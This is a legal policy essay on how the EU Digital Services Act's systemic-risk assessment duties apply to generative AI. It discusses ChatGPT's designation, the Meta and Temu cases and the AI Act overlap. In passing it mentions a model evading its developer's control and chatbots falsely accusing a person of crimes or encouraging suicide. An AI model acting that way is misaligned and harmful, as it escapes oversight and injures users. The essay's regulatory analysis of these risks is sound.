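# Assessing the societal risks of generative AI outputs under platform regulation

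## The duty to assess risks to society

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) is the European Union's main law on online intermediaries, which are companies that carry, store or spread information for other people, such as web hosts, social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Many of its rules concern single items, such as a post that a user reports as illegal. A stricter set applies only to the largest services and covers each service as a whole. Every year, the company behind such a service must assess in writing what harm the service may do to people in the EU, try to reduce that harm and publish the result. The DSA slightly predates ChatGPT and was written mostly with news feeds, advertising and content moderation in mind, but regulators now apply it to generative AI as well.

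A generative AI model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large collection of text, images or recordings and uses them to produce new material in response to instructions. A language model writes a reply piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time, while an image model turns a written description into a picture. This process does not guarantee that a sentence is true or that a pictured event took place, so it can produce convincing fakes as well as useful answers.

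These outputs can fall under platform law in three ways. A user can make an image with any tool and post it on a platform, which then handles it much like any other upload. A platform or search engine can build a generator into its own service, as X did with the chatbot Grok and as search engines do with AI summaries, so one company supplies both the tool and the audience. A chatbot can also be a standalone product, such as ChatGPT, where most conversations have a single reader. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators, named all three as risk factors for children: embedded generators, the spread of AI-generated content on large services, and chatbots.

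### Who has to assess

Under Article 33, the duty applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must first designate the service by formal decision. Providers must publish their user count at least every six months. Someone who only looks at a page counts as an active user, with or without an account, and a person who uses both the app and the website should count once where possible. If a provider does not report its count, the Commission may rely on other information after giving the company ten working days to comment.

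The added duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider. The Commission ends a designation when the service has stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. By the end of August 2026 there were 28 designated services, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' briefing *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service among them, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the added duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

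The duty depends only on a service's size. A small website that generates nothing but sexual deepfakes of real women owes no assessment under these articles, however much damage it does, though other laws may apply to it. The Commission may reconsider which services are covered. On 4 December 2026 it opened a call for evidence on how the DSA is working, which includes questions about the range of services covered, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

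### The four categories of risk

Article 34(1) obliges the provider of a designated service to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks in the Union". The risks may stem from the design or functioning of the service and its related systems, or from how people use it. The regulation does not define "systemic", but it lists four categories of risk that every assessment must cover.

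Point (a) covers the dissemination of illegal content through the service. Content is illegal if it breaks EU or national law, whatever the company's own terms allow. The regulation's recitals (its explanatory preamble) mention child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech and the sale of counterfeit goods. With generative AI, for example, a user might make sexual images of a child with an image model and circulate them on a social network.

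Point (b) covers negative effects on fundamental rights, particularly human dignity, private life, data protection, freedom of expression and media pluralism, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, wrote in its 2026 assessment that generative AI had made fake reviews increasingly hard to tell from legitimate ones. Shoppers who rely on such reviews suffer a consumer harm that doesn't involve deepfakes.

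Point (c) covers negative effects on civic discourse, electoral processes and public security. A fake recording of a candidate admitting to bribery, posted two days before a vote, would fall under this point. In November 2026 the European Commission asked for views on new draft election guidance. Its *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* cites the rapid evolution of generative AI as one reason for the update.

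Point (d) covers gender-based violence, the protection of public health and of minors, and serious consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being. Scott and Jahangir report that Google's 2026 filings added risks related to people's use of AI in connection with suicide and self-harm, and to unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

Point (a) concerns dissemination, which a provider can at least try to measure by counting. The other three concern "actual or foreseeable negative effects", so the provider must reason about how an output affects people, including harm that has not happened yet. The categories also overlap. A sexual deepfake of a real woman may be at once illegal content, an injury to her dignity and privacy, and an act of gender-based violence. Under recital 84, providers should also consider lawful information that contributes to one of the risks.

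Article 34(2) lists the parts of the service that the provider must examine as possible sources of risk: its recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system", its content moderation, its terms and conditions and how it enforces them, the systems that select and show advertisements, and its data practices. The provider must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as fake accounts and automated use, how fast and how widely illegal or rule-breaking content can spread, and regional and linguistic differences. The list does not mention generative AI, but an embedded generator is an algorithmic system on any ordinary reading, and the other factors apply to it with little difficulty. Linguistic differences are relevant, for instance, because a safety filter that stops a request in English may miss the same request in Slovak.

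Under the regulation, providers weigh risks by their severity and probability. Recital 79 suggests considering whether a harm could affect many people, whether it is irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation. Articles 34 and 35 prescribe no scale and set no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, so providers choose their own method.

### One risk through the yearly cycle

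Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram are a useful example because the Commission has published its view of how Meta, which owns both platforms, handled them over several years. Some of these advertisements use AI-generated or manipulated content to make it appear that a public figure has made money from an investment. Clicking on one typically leads to a fraudulent page that asks for payment details.

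Meta must identify the risks itself, without a list from a regulator. A designated service must complete its first assessment by the day the added duties start and a new one at least once a year after that. It must also carry out an ad hoc assessment before launching a function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Under Recital 90, providers should use the best available scientific information and test their assumptions with the groups most affected, which for investment scams might mean fraud victims and consumer organisations. Under Article 34, the scams fall within point (b) as a threat to consumer protection, and an unlawful advertisement also falls within point (a) as illegal content.

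Meta's staff must next analyse the risk. They would look at the advertising system that picks who sees the scam, the fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk, and the moderation process that should catch them. They would then judge the risk's severity and probability. The company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the regulators on request.

Article 35 then calls for "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures tailored to the risks the provider has found. It lists eleven examples, including redesigning a feature, changing the terms, testing algorithms, adapting the advertising system and verifying users' ages. Only one, point (k), specifically addresses synthetic media. It describes prominent markings on any "generated or manipulated image, audio or video" that appreciably resembles real people, objects, places or events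 and falsely appears authentic, together with an easy way for users to indicate such items. This wording excludes text and pictures that nobody would mistake for real. Marking is also only one option, since the article says that measures "may include" it.

TikTok told regulators that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to 31 March 2026, roughly 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir found it unclear whether this was all the synthetic video on the platform, so the figure does not measure prevalence, meaning synthetic video's share of everything people post or watch. Labelling also seems a weak remedy for investment scams, because fraudsters have no reason to declare their fakes and a small label does not recover victims' money. The Commission has suggested that Meta verify who its advertisers are, make bulk reporting easier and exchange warning signals with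 banks.

Article 35 also requires providers to consider how a measure affects fundamental rights. Protecting those rights can conflict with reducing risk. A chatbot that refused every question about an election might lower the risk to the vote, but it would also cut people off from information that point (b) protects.

Article 41 requires the company to have a compliance function, independent of its operational teams, which must make sure that staff identify and properly report all the risks and take suitable measures. The head of this function reports directly to top management, who must approve the company's strategy for these risks and review it at least once a year. Meta then sends the finished report to the Commission and, because its European base is in Ireland, to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

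Article 37 requires the provider to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit firm must not have sold the provider related non-audit services in the previous twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten consecutive years and may not take a fee that depends on the result. The firm gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must add recommendations unless the opinion is "positive". The provider then has one month to adopt a report, which is made public, explaining how it will carry out the recommendations or justifying why it will not.

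The last step in the annual cycle is publication. Within three months of receiving the audit report, Meta must publish it under Article 42, along with the results of its risk assessment, its mitigation measures, its response to the audit and any information about consultations. Because the deadline depends on the audit, regulators may read an assessment months before the public does. The company may also remove confidential information, or details that would endanger security or harm users, from the published version, provided that it sends regulators the complete text and explains what it removed.

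### Who reviews the company's judgment

At each of these steps before the audit, the provider assesses its own service. An argument for this arrangement is that the company holds the data and knows its systems. The European Board for Digital Services also argues that the framework lets enforcement keep pace with technology, since providers can identify harmful features as they appear. But a company has reason to rate its own product as safe. The DSA addresses this problem through later review by several bodies with unequal powers.

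Article 56 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the risk duties, and the designated services pay for its supervision through a yearly fee. The Commission can demand information, inspect premises, and order a company to open its databases and explain its algorithms. If users face urgent and serious damage, it can impose interim measures before the case is over.

Each member state also has a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the provider is based receives the reports and may demand data to check compliance. Coordinators elsewhere can ask the Commission to look into a suspected breach. The coordinators sit on the European Board for Digital Services, where each member state has one vote and the Commission is a non-voting chair. The Board is advisory and cannot impose fines, though the Commission must take "utmost account"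 of its views on preliminary findings. It also publishes a yearly overview of the most prominent risks across all designated services.

Article 40 also lets researchers check providers' work. A coordinator can grant "vetted" status to a researcher who belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the funding, can keep the data secure and promises to publish the results free of charge. The provider must then give the researcher the data needed for a specific study of systemic risks or mitigation measures. It has 15 days to ask for a change to the request, on the ground that it lacks the data or that access would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Researchers at non-profit organisations also qualify for access to data that is publicly accessible on the service.

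The Commission has now issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and drew on outside evidence, the company's replies and complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, Meta had not properly assessed how severe or probable the risk was, nor looked closely enough at tactics such as AI-generated impersonation. Meta had identified the risk, yet the risk "remained largely unchanged" through the company's first four annual reports. Meta may see the file and reply, and the Board will give its view before the Commission makes a decision.

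If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, with a separate ceiling of 1% for offences such as supplying misleading information. A poor risk assessment is enough by itself to bring a fine, as the case of Temu, an online marketplace, shows. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) faulted the company's 2024 assessment for relying on general information about online retail rather than evidence about Temu's own shop, and for seriously underestimating how often buyers would meet illegal goods. Instead of relying on the company's estimate, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products on the site and test them, and a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A chatbot provider that based its assessment on general literature about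 AI seems open to the same objection, and the Commission could test a chatbot's answers more cheaply than a charger. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reads this and similar cases as signs that the regulator now expects more than a procedural exercise.

The process is slow, however. The Commission opened its case against Temu on 31 October 2024, sent preliminary findings in July 2025 and imposed the fine in May 2026. Temu then had to submit an action plan for the Board's opinion and the Commission's approval. On 26 October 2026, almost two years after opening the case, the Commission accepted the plan, which includes a risk analysis specific to the platform and "reliable metrics" for its measures (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital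 law*, 2026). Temu has another four months to produce an interim assessment. An AI company may replace its main model several times in such a period.

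## What makes a risk systemic

The DSA does not define "systemic", and its four categories of risk may not be a complete list. Article 34 requires an assessment to "include" them, which suggests a minimum. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) read the list as non-exhaustive in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. According to Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Meta has added its own category, "Deceptive and Misleading", while the other social media companies reviewed kept to the four. A workable definition is a possible harm in one of the four categories that stems from a designated service's design, functioning or use. The rest of the concept comes from a few phrases in the articles and recitals.

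### How the text builds the concept

A "foreseeable" negative effect is one that a careful company could expect from what it knows about its service and its users. The regulation sets no period over which to look ahead. In *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, a study for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh (2024) points out that the choice of period can decide whether a problem looks like a one-off or a pattern. In Article 34(1), the word "serious" appears only in the clause on physical and mental well-being, so a provider cannot ignore an effect on civic discourse merely because it is mild.

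A common way to combine severity and probability is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of harming 10,000 people and a one-in-ten chance of harming 100 people both give an average of ten people harmed. This formula leaves out differences that are relevant under recital 79.

The recital gives no figure for the "large number" of people that a harm might affect. Its other two tests, irreversibility and difficulty of remedy, overlap, but a harm can meet one and not the other. A search engine can correct a false AI summary within a day, so the error is reversible, but the company may have no way to find the readers who have already acted on it. The recital introduces these tests with the words "for example" and "could", and uses them to judge how significant an effect is. They help a provider rank its risks, and a harm that fails one of them may still belong in the assessment.

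Scale also helps make a risk systemic. According to recital 76 of the DSA, once a service reaches a significant share of the population, its risks may have a disproportionate impact. Recital 80 adds that illegal content may pose a significant systemic risk where it can spread rapidly and widely, for instance through accounts with many followers. That description fits a viral post better than a chatbot conversation with a single reader. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, took a broader view in its comments on the draft law. It argued that a harm can become systemic through "contagion", by affecting public institutions or social systems, or through accumulation, when harms add up until they change the wider social environment. Harm from private chatbot conversations would mostly have to become systemic through accumulation.

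A risk can be systemic before anyone has suffered harm. The European Board for Digital Services writes in its second annual report that there is "a difference between a risk of harm and harm actually occurring", and it makes the same distinction between the risk of violating a right and an actual violation. The provider must act on a systemic risk even if no harm has followed. A chatbot company therefore cannot justify an empty assessment by saying that it knows of no victims. Nor does one bad incident prove that the company assessed the risk badly.

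Risks are easily confused with harms that have already occurred. Watolla criticises the Board's first report for covering only risks that had already materialised, but supports this with a quotation that means the opposite, that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". The experts Marsh consulted also disagreed about how much real-world impact a researcher must show. Some doubted that election disinformation was a systemic risk if it was unlikely to change the result. Others thought it unrealistic to demand proof of impact, since the law requires providers to assess risks. The wording of Article 34 supports the second group on whether a provider must assess a risk, but how highly the provider should rank that risk still depends partly on the probability of an effect.

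### The same term in financial law and the AI Act

Lawyers took the term "systemic risk" from finance, where it has a narrower meaning. The EU regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010 defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. The classic case is a bank run. One bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money, depositors elsewhere panic and withdraw their savings, and sound banks fail too. The risk is systemic because this chain of failures threatens the whole system. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea to studies of the 1930s, when local failures spread in this way.

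The European Systemic Risk Board (2026) applied this meaning to AI in a warning dated 25 June 2026. It wrote that the most capable models can find flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks within minutes or hours, a job that used to take experts days or weeks. Banks must test a software fix before installing it. If many critical flaws are found at once, they may have to choose between staying exposed and installing fixes with less testing, which could cause outages. Because financial institutions depend on one another and on the same software, simultaneous failures could spread and destroy confidence in the financial system.

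The DSA does not require such a chain. A single service can create a systemic risk by itself, and no institution has to be in danger of collapse. Some commentators have proposed borrowing from the financial definition by requiring a risk to affect several platforms, but most of the experts in Marsh's discussions thought this unhelpfully restrictive. It would, for example, exclude a dangerous feature that only one chatbot has. The financial comparison is still a useful reminder that a harm may look small on each service but be severe across all of them, so a company examining only its own product could miss it.

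The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024, gives "systemic risk" a third meaning, which concerns general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build products on them. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products built on it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

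The word "specific" is hard to interpret. If it excluded every type of risk that older models also pose, little would remain, since those models can already help with hacking or produce propaganda. Hacker and colleagues conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that the Act covers a risk when it is markedly greater in the most advanced models. Help with building a biological weapon fits this reading. False statements fit it poorly because newer models tend to make fewer of them, although people may believe a fluent model's errors more readily. Sexual deepfakes also fit poorly, since fairly ordinary image models can make them. The DSA's definition does not depend on how advanced a model is or require an effect on the market.

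### What both laws ask of one company

A company such as OpenAI, which develops large models and also runs a designated service, can have duties under both the AI Act and the DSA. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test the model, including adversarially, to assess and reduce its risks at EU level, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. The DSA requires the company to examine the service through which people use the model. For ChatGPT, an AI Act assessment might examine whether the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A DSA assessment might examine whether the chatbot's friendly tone and memory of past conversations lead teenagers to depend on it.

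Jahangir (2025) interviewed two academics for *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* before the Commission designated ChatGPT, and they stressed different sides of this arrangement. Joan Barata, a visiting law professor in Porto, saw "clear overlaps" between the two laws' duties on systemic risk. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law in Amsterdam, expected the DSA to widen the investigation from the model's own risks to the ways people might use it, such as spreading illegal content. Both seem right. A test for harmful manipulation could serve either assessment, but laboratory tests of a model cannot show who uses the finished product or how a search engine presents its answers.

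Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplicate work. When a company embeds a model in a designated service, the DSA's risk rules apply to the model, and regulators should presume that the company has met the corresponding AI Act duties. The presumption fails if the model is found to pose significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. A model evading its developer's control would plausibly be such a risk. An ability to attack banks' computers is harder to classify, since a company could argue that "public security" in Article 34(1)(c) already covers it. The presumption also appears to cover only the model's use within the designated service. If OpenAI sells the model behind ChatGPT to a hospital software company, a DSA assessment of ChatGPT would give regulators little information about that use.

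Hacker and colleagues accept the presumption only if the DSA assessment actually examines the model and service together. For Microsoft's search engine Bing, for example, a good score on a model safety test would not be enough. Microsoft would also have to consider how AI answers change what people find and how a search engine's reach turns a model's error into a widespread false belief.

The AI Act's enforcement powers are recent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the role of the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office's authority now extends to AI systems that are embedded in very large platforms and search engines, or that are themselves such services. The second category matters for ChatGPT because the chatbot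 is the service. Exceptions include AI for law enforcement, border management and the courts. The office's exclusive competence and its enforcement tools have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The DSA's ceiling is 6% of turnover. The Commission enforces both laws against a company like OpenAI, so any conflicting demands would come from two parts of the same institution.

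### Three answers from a chatbot

Suppose a designated chatbot falsely accuses one private person of a crime, on rare occasions encourages a user to commit suicide, and leans slightly towards one side in all its answers on politics. Applying the DSA's tests to these three cases gives a different pattern of results for each.

| Test | False accusation against one person | Rare encouragement of suicide | Slight slant in every answer |
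|---|---|---|---|
| Category in Article 34(1) | (b), perhaps also (a) | (d), and (b) if the user is a child | (c), perhaps also (b) |
| Severity for each person | High | Extreme | Slight |
| Probability | Low for any named person | Low per user, high across the service | Slant certain, effect uncertain |
| Large number affected | No | Few directly | Yes |
| Irreversible | In part | Yes, if a death follows | Yes, if it changes an election |
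| Difficult to remedy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The accusation resembles a real case in which ChatGPT wrongly linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. Hacker and colleagues think that even an injury this serious may not be systemic if it remains exceptional. The provider can stop the model from repeating the claim, but it may be unable to trace everyone who read or copied it. A single accusation fails the test of numbers, but the model's general tendency to invent crimes might meet it, because it could hurt anyone whose name a user types in. Most of Marsh's respondents thought that a specific case could help reveal a wider problem. The provider should therefore treat the Norwegian man's complaint as evidence of that tendency and find out how often the model invents crimes.

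Even if each user is very unlikely to receive a dangerous answer about suicide, a large service can give many such answers. If *n* people use a service and each has the same small chance *p* of receiving one in a given month, the expected number who do is *n* × *p*. Jahangir reports that ChatGPT's search feature alone averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months before October 2025. At an invented rate of one user in a million, about 120 people would receive such an answer every month, which makes the risk foreseeable. The true rate has to be measured, and most of these people might come to no harm, but a death is irreversible. This risk therefore belongs near the top of an assessment even though it directly affects few people.

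The slant is the hardest case. It reaches every user who asks about politics, and even a mild effect on civic discourse falls within point (c). Newspapers lean too, but in different directions, and readers usually know which. If tens of millions of people consult the same model, its errors all lean the same way, a danger that Hacker and colleagues describe as a monoculture. The harm would be systemic in CERRE's sense, because it accumulates. But this depends on the slant changing what people believe or how they vote. An inaccurate product that changes neither has little effect on democracy, but if the slant does sway voters, nobody can easily identify them or rerun the election. A provider should assess this risk, but it cannot rate the severity without evidence of how much the slant persuades users.

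### The objection that the concept is too open

Critics argue that a concept broad enough to cover all three cases lets powerful people choose what counts as a systemic risk. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* finds that the DSA "vaguely defines" the kinds and sources of risk, and calls systemic risk assessments "unknown territory for industry, academics, and regulators alike". Other legal scholars, whose work Hacker and colleagues survey, fear that the DSA's open list of risks invites political pressure and bargaining with companies. It is also unclear whether the "system" is a recommendation algorithm, the whole platform or the wider online world.

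Providers can use this freedom to their advantage. Watolla found that very few define systemic risk. X came closer than most, writing that many harms on its service "appear as extensions of often already rapidly evolving offline risks". Watolla objects that this shifts responsibility from the company's design choices to bad actors. Companies also divide severity into different components and rate it on different scales, so a "medium" risk at one company may not match one at another.

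Regulators also have discretion. Marsh mentions the danger that "civic discourse" or "public security" could be interpreted too broadly for political ends, which is one source of the free-expression objection to the DSA. Financial supervisors, by contrast, have comparatively explicit mandates and indicators. Palumbo, one of the scholars in the survey, worries that risk management under the DSA and the AI Act gives officials political discretion with a weaker democratic basis.

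For Marsh's study, AlgorithmWatch collected more than 30 real cases and picked seven from the "grey area", including deepfakes on Meta's platforms during an election in Slovakia. It then asked outside experts whether these cases were evidence of a systemic risk. The experts often reached very different conclusions. They disagreed mainly about how to balance free speech against other risks and how much real-world impact a case had to show. Only five experts, mostly from civil society groups, sent full written answers, so the results don't show how common such disagreement is. Marsh does not consider the disagreement a fundamental problem, because researchers do not make enforcement decisions. That reasoning is fair for researchers, but it does little to reassure a company that faces a fine.

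The case for an open definition is that a closed list would miss new harms. The DSA's categories cover emotional dependence on a chatbot without any amendment, although legislators did not write them with chatbots in mind. The Board values this flexibility, particularly for protecting children. The AI Act's rules are more precise. Its code of practice, which experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and large-scale falsehood can be considered only in a more general step of the process, and Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies will give them much attention. A strict definition could also exclude useful evidence. Marsh argues that if researchers had to prove causation or supply exact probabilities, many relevant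 methods and insights would be lost, and companies might concentrate on the risks that are easiest to count.

This reply justifies an open list of harms better than an open method of weighing them. The Commission could leave the categories as they are and still require each provider to state what it means by a systemic risk, how many people it counts as a large number and how far ahead it has looked. Some of Marsh's participants wanted enforcement to work roughly this way when speech and safety conflict, with each company publishing how it balances the two and keeping to it. Others replied that companies should not judge harms that fall on the rest of society.

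Regulators can also enforce the rules without settling what counts as systemic. In the Temu case, the Commission objected to the quality of the company's evidence, which it could judge without a general theory of systemic risk. Marsh's participants often found it clearer that a platform had failed to take a simple protective step, such as paying for better moderation, than that the underlying risk was "systemic enough".

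## Which generated outputs the duty covers

Article 34 does not mention AI-generated text or images. They belong in a risk assessment only if they have some connection to a designated service. The argument for including them has three premises:

1. A provider must assess systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of its designated service and related systems, or from how people use the service.
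2. The generator that makes the outputs is part of a designated service or is a related system.
3. The outputs can cause at least one of the effects listed in Article 34(1).

If all three premises hold, the provider must assess the outputs. The first follows the wording of the article, but it assumes that the Commission was entitled to designate the service. The DSA applies only to intermediaries, and a company whose software writes the content may not be an intermediary.

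The duty covers uploaded outputs even without the second premise. Suppose someone makes a fake photograph of a riot with a small image generator and posts it on Facebook. The risk stems from the use of Facebook, so Meta must consider it, but the company behind the generator does not have to carry out an assessment. The second premise matters when regulators want a provider to examine the generator too, as in the main example, ChatGPT.

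### ChatGPT as a search engine

OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that since that year both the Commission and OpenAI, in its transparency reports, have treated the chatbot as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines. The stricter duties depended on the number of users. OpenAI's average count of monthly EU users for the search feature rose by almost a third, from 120.4 million to about 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026 (Search Engine Journal).

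For a time the Commission seemed unsure how the law applied. In October 2025 it said large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company integrated them into an already designated service, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. A Commission source later gave a different view in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The source compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send a user to a website, and said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok.

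On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Only two services were in that category before: Google Search, with 364 million declared monthly users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The companies supplied all these figures, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing how they were counted.

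The Commission's public explanation was brief. As quoted by Pinsent Masons, it described ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and therefore as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The Commission had still not published the decision itself on 3 September, when the legal scholar Tobias Mast commented on it in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026).

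The European Commission says the added duties begin in January 2027, four months after notification. Press reports disagree on the date. PPC Land gives the end of December, while *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) gives the end of November, three months after the decision. OpenAI's first risk assessment is due when the duties begin, but it will be published only after the audit. If the first audit takes a full year, the public might not read the assessment until spring 2028.

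Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter a query on any subject, searches "in principle, all websites" and returns "results in any format". ChatGPT with web search easily meets most of this definition, since a written summary is a format. Its search is incomplete because some publishers block OpenAI's web crawler, the program that collects pages. But Google's search is incomplete too, and Google is still regarded as a search engine. It indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages (Lorente and Gardhouse, *Between search and platform*, 2026).

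Recital 119 of the AI Act also supports the Commission. It describes a chatbot that searches in principle all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates "a single output that combines different sources of information". A recital in a 2024 law cannot change a definition from 2022, but it is good evidence that EU legislators thought the definition could include chatbots. Its support is limited, because it applies only "to the extent that" the chatbot performs such searches.

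In *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Jacob Schaal and two co-authors had urged the Commission to take this step. They noted that when the Commission fined X in December 2025, it put substance over formal classification in deciding who counted as the "provider", and they wanted it to take the same approach to search engines. They acknowledged that no court had yet applied Article 3(j) to generative AI. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations in the EU courts, and a similar dispute over a chatbot could bring the definition before judges.

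### Whether a company that writes the answers is an intermediary

The word "intermediary" is the most problematic part of the definition in Article 3(j). The DSA lists three kinds of intermediary service. A mere conduit, such as an internet access provider, transmits information. A caching service stores it temporarily to make transmission more efficient. A hosting service stores information "provided by, and at the request of" its users, as a social network does with posts. Search engines don't fit neatly into any of these, and the DSA calls them intermediaries without including them in the list. During the negotiations, the Council of the European Union wanted to list them separately, but the final law does not.

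Lorente and Gardhouse, who work at The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, would treat search engines as hosting services because they store users' queries to personalise and improve results. They extend this to ChatGPT, which stores prompts so that people can continue earlier conversations. They also think that custom GPTs meet the definition of an online platform, which is a hosting service that also disseminates its users' information to the public. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a paying user has set up with particular instructions and files and can make available to everyone else. On this view, ChatGPT is both a search engine and a platform, and OpenAI should assess the risks of both.

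A 2023 paper by Hacker and colleagues, which Lorente and Gardhouse quote, reaches the opposite conclusion about hosting. It argues that a person who types a prompt requests information but hardly provides it, because the model produces the text. The paper also relies on a 2011 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can lose host status by giving up its neutral position, for example by promoting what its users offer. A company whose model writes the content is more involved than one that only promotes it.

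Lorente and Gardhouse accept this argument for the model's outputs, but reply that users do provide the prompts and the instructions for custom GPTs. That may be enough to make ChatGPT a hosting service. Their suggestion that the key risks arise in this stored material is less convincing. If a chatbot gives a sick person dangerous medical advice, the harm comes from the answer, not the stored question.

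However, the case for coverage does not depend on their reply. Article 34 requires the provider of a designated service to assess risks from the service's design and functioning, not only from content that users supply, and ChatGPT functions by writing answers. Google must likewise examine how it ranks websites, although no user provides the ranking. The objection of Hacker and colleagues is therefore a reason to doubt that a chatbot qualifies for designation as a host, but it does not justify leaving the answers out of the assessment once the Commission has designated the service.

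A court could still reject the search engine label on this objection if it held that every intermediary must be neutral towards the content. Marco Bassini, a law professor in Tilburg, discusses this possibility in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*. Search engines normally point to material that other people wrote, and he sees little difference between compiling such material and editing it. He thinks the words "any format" give the Commission an argument, though legislators chose them before generative AI had much influence on how people find information. Mast considers the classification reasonable and the DSA a good fit in principle, although some provisions fit imperfectly because chatbots also create their own content.

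### The proposal to trade duties for protection

The same uncertainty affects who is liable when an answer is illegal. A host is normally not liable for a user's illegal post unless it fails to act after learning of it. OpenAI would struggle to claim this protection for text its own model generated. In *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, April 2026), Bassini and Andrea Palumbo proposed a "stick-and-carrot" solution. Providers of generative AI would accept the DSA's risk duties and its procedure for reporting illegal content in return for a host's limited liability.

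Bassini and Palumbo make a strong case for the duties. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk deal with the model, but some safeguards belong in the finished product that people use. With self-harm, for example, a developer can test the model and filter what it writes, while the chatbot's interface can warn the user, interrupt the conversation or contact the emergency services. Bassini and Palumbo also find it paradoxical to impose duties on X because it contains a chatbot but to exempt standalone chatbots that pose similar risks.

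The case for limited liability is weaker. Hosts are protected because they do not control what strangers upload, whereas OpenAI trains its model and decides how the product behaves. Reporting also works less well for a chatbot, because a social network can delete a defamatory post but a chatbot may repeat the falsehood in different words. Bassini and Palumbo answer that strict liability would be harsh when even the provider cannot fully explain the model's output, and that lighter rules would help European companies compete. They expect small and medium-sized companies below the DSA's user threshold to benefit most. But those companies would gain the protection without having to assess systemic risks, which is much of what providers are supposed to do in exchange.

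### What counts as a related system

A provider must still assess a generator that isn't part of the designated service if it is a "related system". The DSA does not define this term, and Article 34(1) specifies only that it includes algorithmic systems. Under Recital 84, providers should focus on the systems "that may contribute to the risks", including recommender and advertising systems. *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) observes that these examples predate generative AI. Nothing in the DSA limits related systems to these examples.

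A narrow reading would include only systems that help deliver the designated service, such as the software that selects its advertisements. A broad reading would include any connected system that adds to the service's risks. Yaşar prefers the broad reading and looks at how closely a company has joined the system to the service. She thinks Grok may be a related system of X partly because people can open the chatbot within X and post its pictures there directly, and because one company group runs both.

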